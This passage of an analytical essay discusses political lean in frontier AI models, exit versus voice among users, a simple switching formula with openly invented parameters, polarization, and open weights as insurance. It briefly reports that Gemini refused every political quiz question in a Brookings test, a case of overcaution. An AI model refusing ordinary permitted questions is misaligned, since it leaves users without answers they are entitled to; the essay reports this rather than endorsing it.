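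From 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because there were too few frequencies for the market to supply every voice. The FCC repealed it in 1987, arguing that Americans by then had many sources of news. By the same reasoning, the fewer frontier models there are, the stronger the case for requiring each one to be balanced. But many people believe the doctrine led stations to avoid controversy, and AI companies can respond in the same way. In the Brookings test, Google's Gemini refused to answer any of the political quiz questions, however often the researchers asked.

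Two arrangements might give people a choice at the frontier without anyone building a second frontier model. Hall suggests in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that outside groups, including political organisations, could write the ideological lenses that a chatbot offers. Federal guidance would apparently allow this, since it lets models take sides when users ask. A developer could also let customers fine-tune its model while keeping the weights on its own machines. Thinking Machines, which sells this service, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it captures most of the benefits of openness. Fine-tuning would probably change the model more deeply than instructions do. In both arrangements, however, the developer can watch what people do and withdraw access.

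### The threat to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose. Complaints carry more weight when the organisation knows that people could leave, so people who can't easily be heard can sometimes get their way by threatening to go.

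Open models might restrain closed developers even if few people use them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, makes this case for business customers on the blog of Armilla, a company that sells services to businesses using AI. He argues that open models don't need to beat the frontier labs, but do need to give buyers a "credible right to exit", which limits what the labs can charge and dictate. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, fears that without an "open-weights floor" a few labs could raise their prices and keep most of the gains from AI. He adds that this fear may be unwarranted, because faster hardware could make good-enough models easier to train.

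Whether exit is credible depends on how good the alternative is. In the formula for choosing between a closed model and a derivative, a person weighs political distance by α and capability by κ. If the derivative matches her politics exactly, she will be indifferent between the two when the closed model's distance from her is

$$d^* = \frac{\kappa \times \text{capability gap} + S}{\alpha}$$

where S is the cost of switching. The developer can move its model that far from her before she prefers to leave. With α = 2 and no switching cost, the limits are:

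| Capability gap | Distance tolerated, κ = 0.05 | Distance tolerated, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 8 points | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 12 points | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The values of κ are again invented. The political scale runs from −1 to 1, so somebody at 0.4 is at most 1.4 from any model. If she needs a strong model (κ = 0.2) and the derivative is 12 points behind, she will tolerate almost any political position in a closed model. If the gap were 4 points, she would leave a closed model at −0.3, which is 0.7 away from her. The capability of open models therefore matters even for people who never use one, because it determines how far their developer can move from their views before they leave.

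The difficulty of switching providers limits choice further. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that users can't easily move their past conversations, or the personalisation built on them, to another provider, though a large enough difference in price and performance can outweigh this. Among 170 active users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% used two or more assistants and the average was 2.83, which suggests that changing assistants is fairly easy. But most of that movement is probably between the leading closed assistants, whose values are similar.

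The protests over GPT-4o show how users respond when exit isn't credible. When OpenAI decided to withdraw the model, users who had grown attached to it campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), they couldn't simply leave because they depended on ChatGPT for work and study, and many felt that the companion they knew existed only there, so voice was their only option. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) similarly concludes from the campaign that other models aren't a viable alternative for people who can't bring their established ways of working to them.

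Hirschman also saw how exit could make things worse. Nigeria's railways faced competition from lorries and kept performing badly. The customers who cared most about good service moved to the roads, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, and public money covered the lost revenue.

If a weak dissenting model attracts the people who object most strongly to a closed assistant's values, the assistant's developer could lose its best critics and hardly notice the missing subscriptions. The remaining users' ratings might then pull the assistant further from the people who left, as in the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues. The developer also learns less from a cancellation than from a complaint, since it may not find out whether the subscriber objected to the price or the politics. Critics of a closed model could therefore gain more from weak alternatives by staying and threatening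 to switch.

### Choice at the frontier and shared facts

Offering more choice at the frontier could increase polarization, which is a reason against it even if it costs nothing. The Brookings researchers advise against training alternative models that lean more conservative, because these would "further polarize an already siloed information ecosystem". Rozado expects that, as open models catch up and fine-tuning becomes cheaper, people will build models for particular ideological, moral or religious outlooks. He worries that users will then choose whichever model reinforces their existing beliefs.

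But Rozado thinks uniformity is dangerous too. He combined four measures of political bias and found that all 20 of the conversational models he tested leaned left. If that continued, he argues, people might have fewer perspectives to draw on when solving problems. The public could also split between those who accept AI's answers as authoritative and those who see it as a tool of manipulation. People would then agree on fewer facts, since those who distrust every assistant would reject accurate answers along with slanted ones.

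Hall shares the worry about echo chambers but still thinks a choice of models "lowers the stakes" and leaves people feeling less coerced.

A wider choice of values among frontier models would almost certainly lead more people to sort themselves by values. In the earlier example, closing a 12-point gap roughly triples the chance that someone who needs a strong model picks the derivative. At present, then, some people keep using the same models as everyone else because models with dissenting values are weaker. This is a poor way to protect a common set of facts, because it penalises only people whose values differ from those of the frontier models.

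Much of the danger may come from an assistant's sources rather than its values. The less accurate of the two bots that He and colleagues built searched only right-leaning sites, and many of the articles that Truth Search cited in the Brookings test had little to do with the question. Two assistants could read the same medical literature, agree on what a treatment does, and still give different advice about whether to accept it. A lens that changes only how an assistant weighs evidence should therefore carry less risk than one that also changes its sources, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

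Newspaper history suggests that a market of openly partisan sources need not stay that way. Free Systems cites research by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that almost 90% of the American urban dailies covering politics in 1870 advertised a link to a party. Neutral reporting spread in the twentieth century as printing became cheaper and papers began to compete on facts. Cable television and the internet later revived partisan news, so competition can push toward either neutral or partisan reporting.

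Whichever way developers offer a choice of values, they have to keep the safeguards against serious harm, such as help with biological weapons.

### What weaker dissent is good for

Dissenting models that trail the frontier are still useful for preserving outlooks that might otherwise disappear from AI. Unlike a community's books, a model trained on them can try to answer questions that no member has yet considered. How much of an outlook a model preserves depends on its training, and a shallow derivative like Gab's Arya might preserve little more than slogans.

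Outsiders can also study open models. Thinking Machines points out that every model carries its trainers' assumptions, and that open weights make these "inspectable and revisable". A researcher can compare a raw model with its fine-tuned version to find where a political lean entered, as Sakhawat and colleagues did with Llama 3. This can be done with weaker models too, although the findings may not hold for closed models trained differently.

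Weaker open models with dissenting values matter most as insurance against losing access to an outlook. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that once weights are released "they cannot be withdrawn". He was warning about dangerous models, though he also opposed a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The same permanence means that a company cannot take back an open model that people value. Had OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, the model's admirers could have kept it running whatever the company decided.

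The insurance loses value over time for some uses but not others. A downloaded model will always explain a religious teaching as well as it did on the first day. But the frontier moves about 14.5 points a year, so a model that trails it by 8 points today will trail by 37 in two years. By then it will be nearly useless in a contest with a frontier model, and it won't know about anything that happened after its training.

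It also doesn't protect everyone equally. US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. A ban would have affected the businesses that host these models for people without powerful machines, while private individuals with the hardware to run their own copies could have kept using them.

Somebody also has to keep paying for new open models to replace the old ones. Artzi notes that volunteers can write open-source software with little more than their time, while training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. If Chinese labs have used distillation, he adds, open models have relied partly on closed labs' spending. The future of open models may depend on Chinese industrial policy, which outsiders can't easily interpret. A community that wants this insurance to last should therefore download good models while they are available, and may eventually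 have to help pay for new ones.
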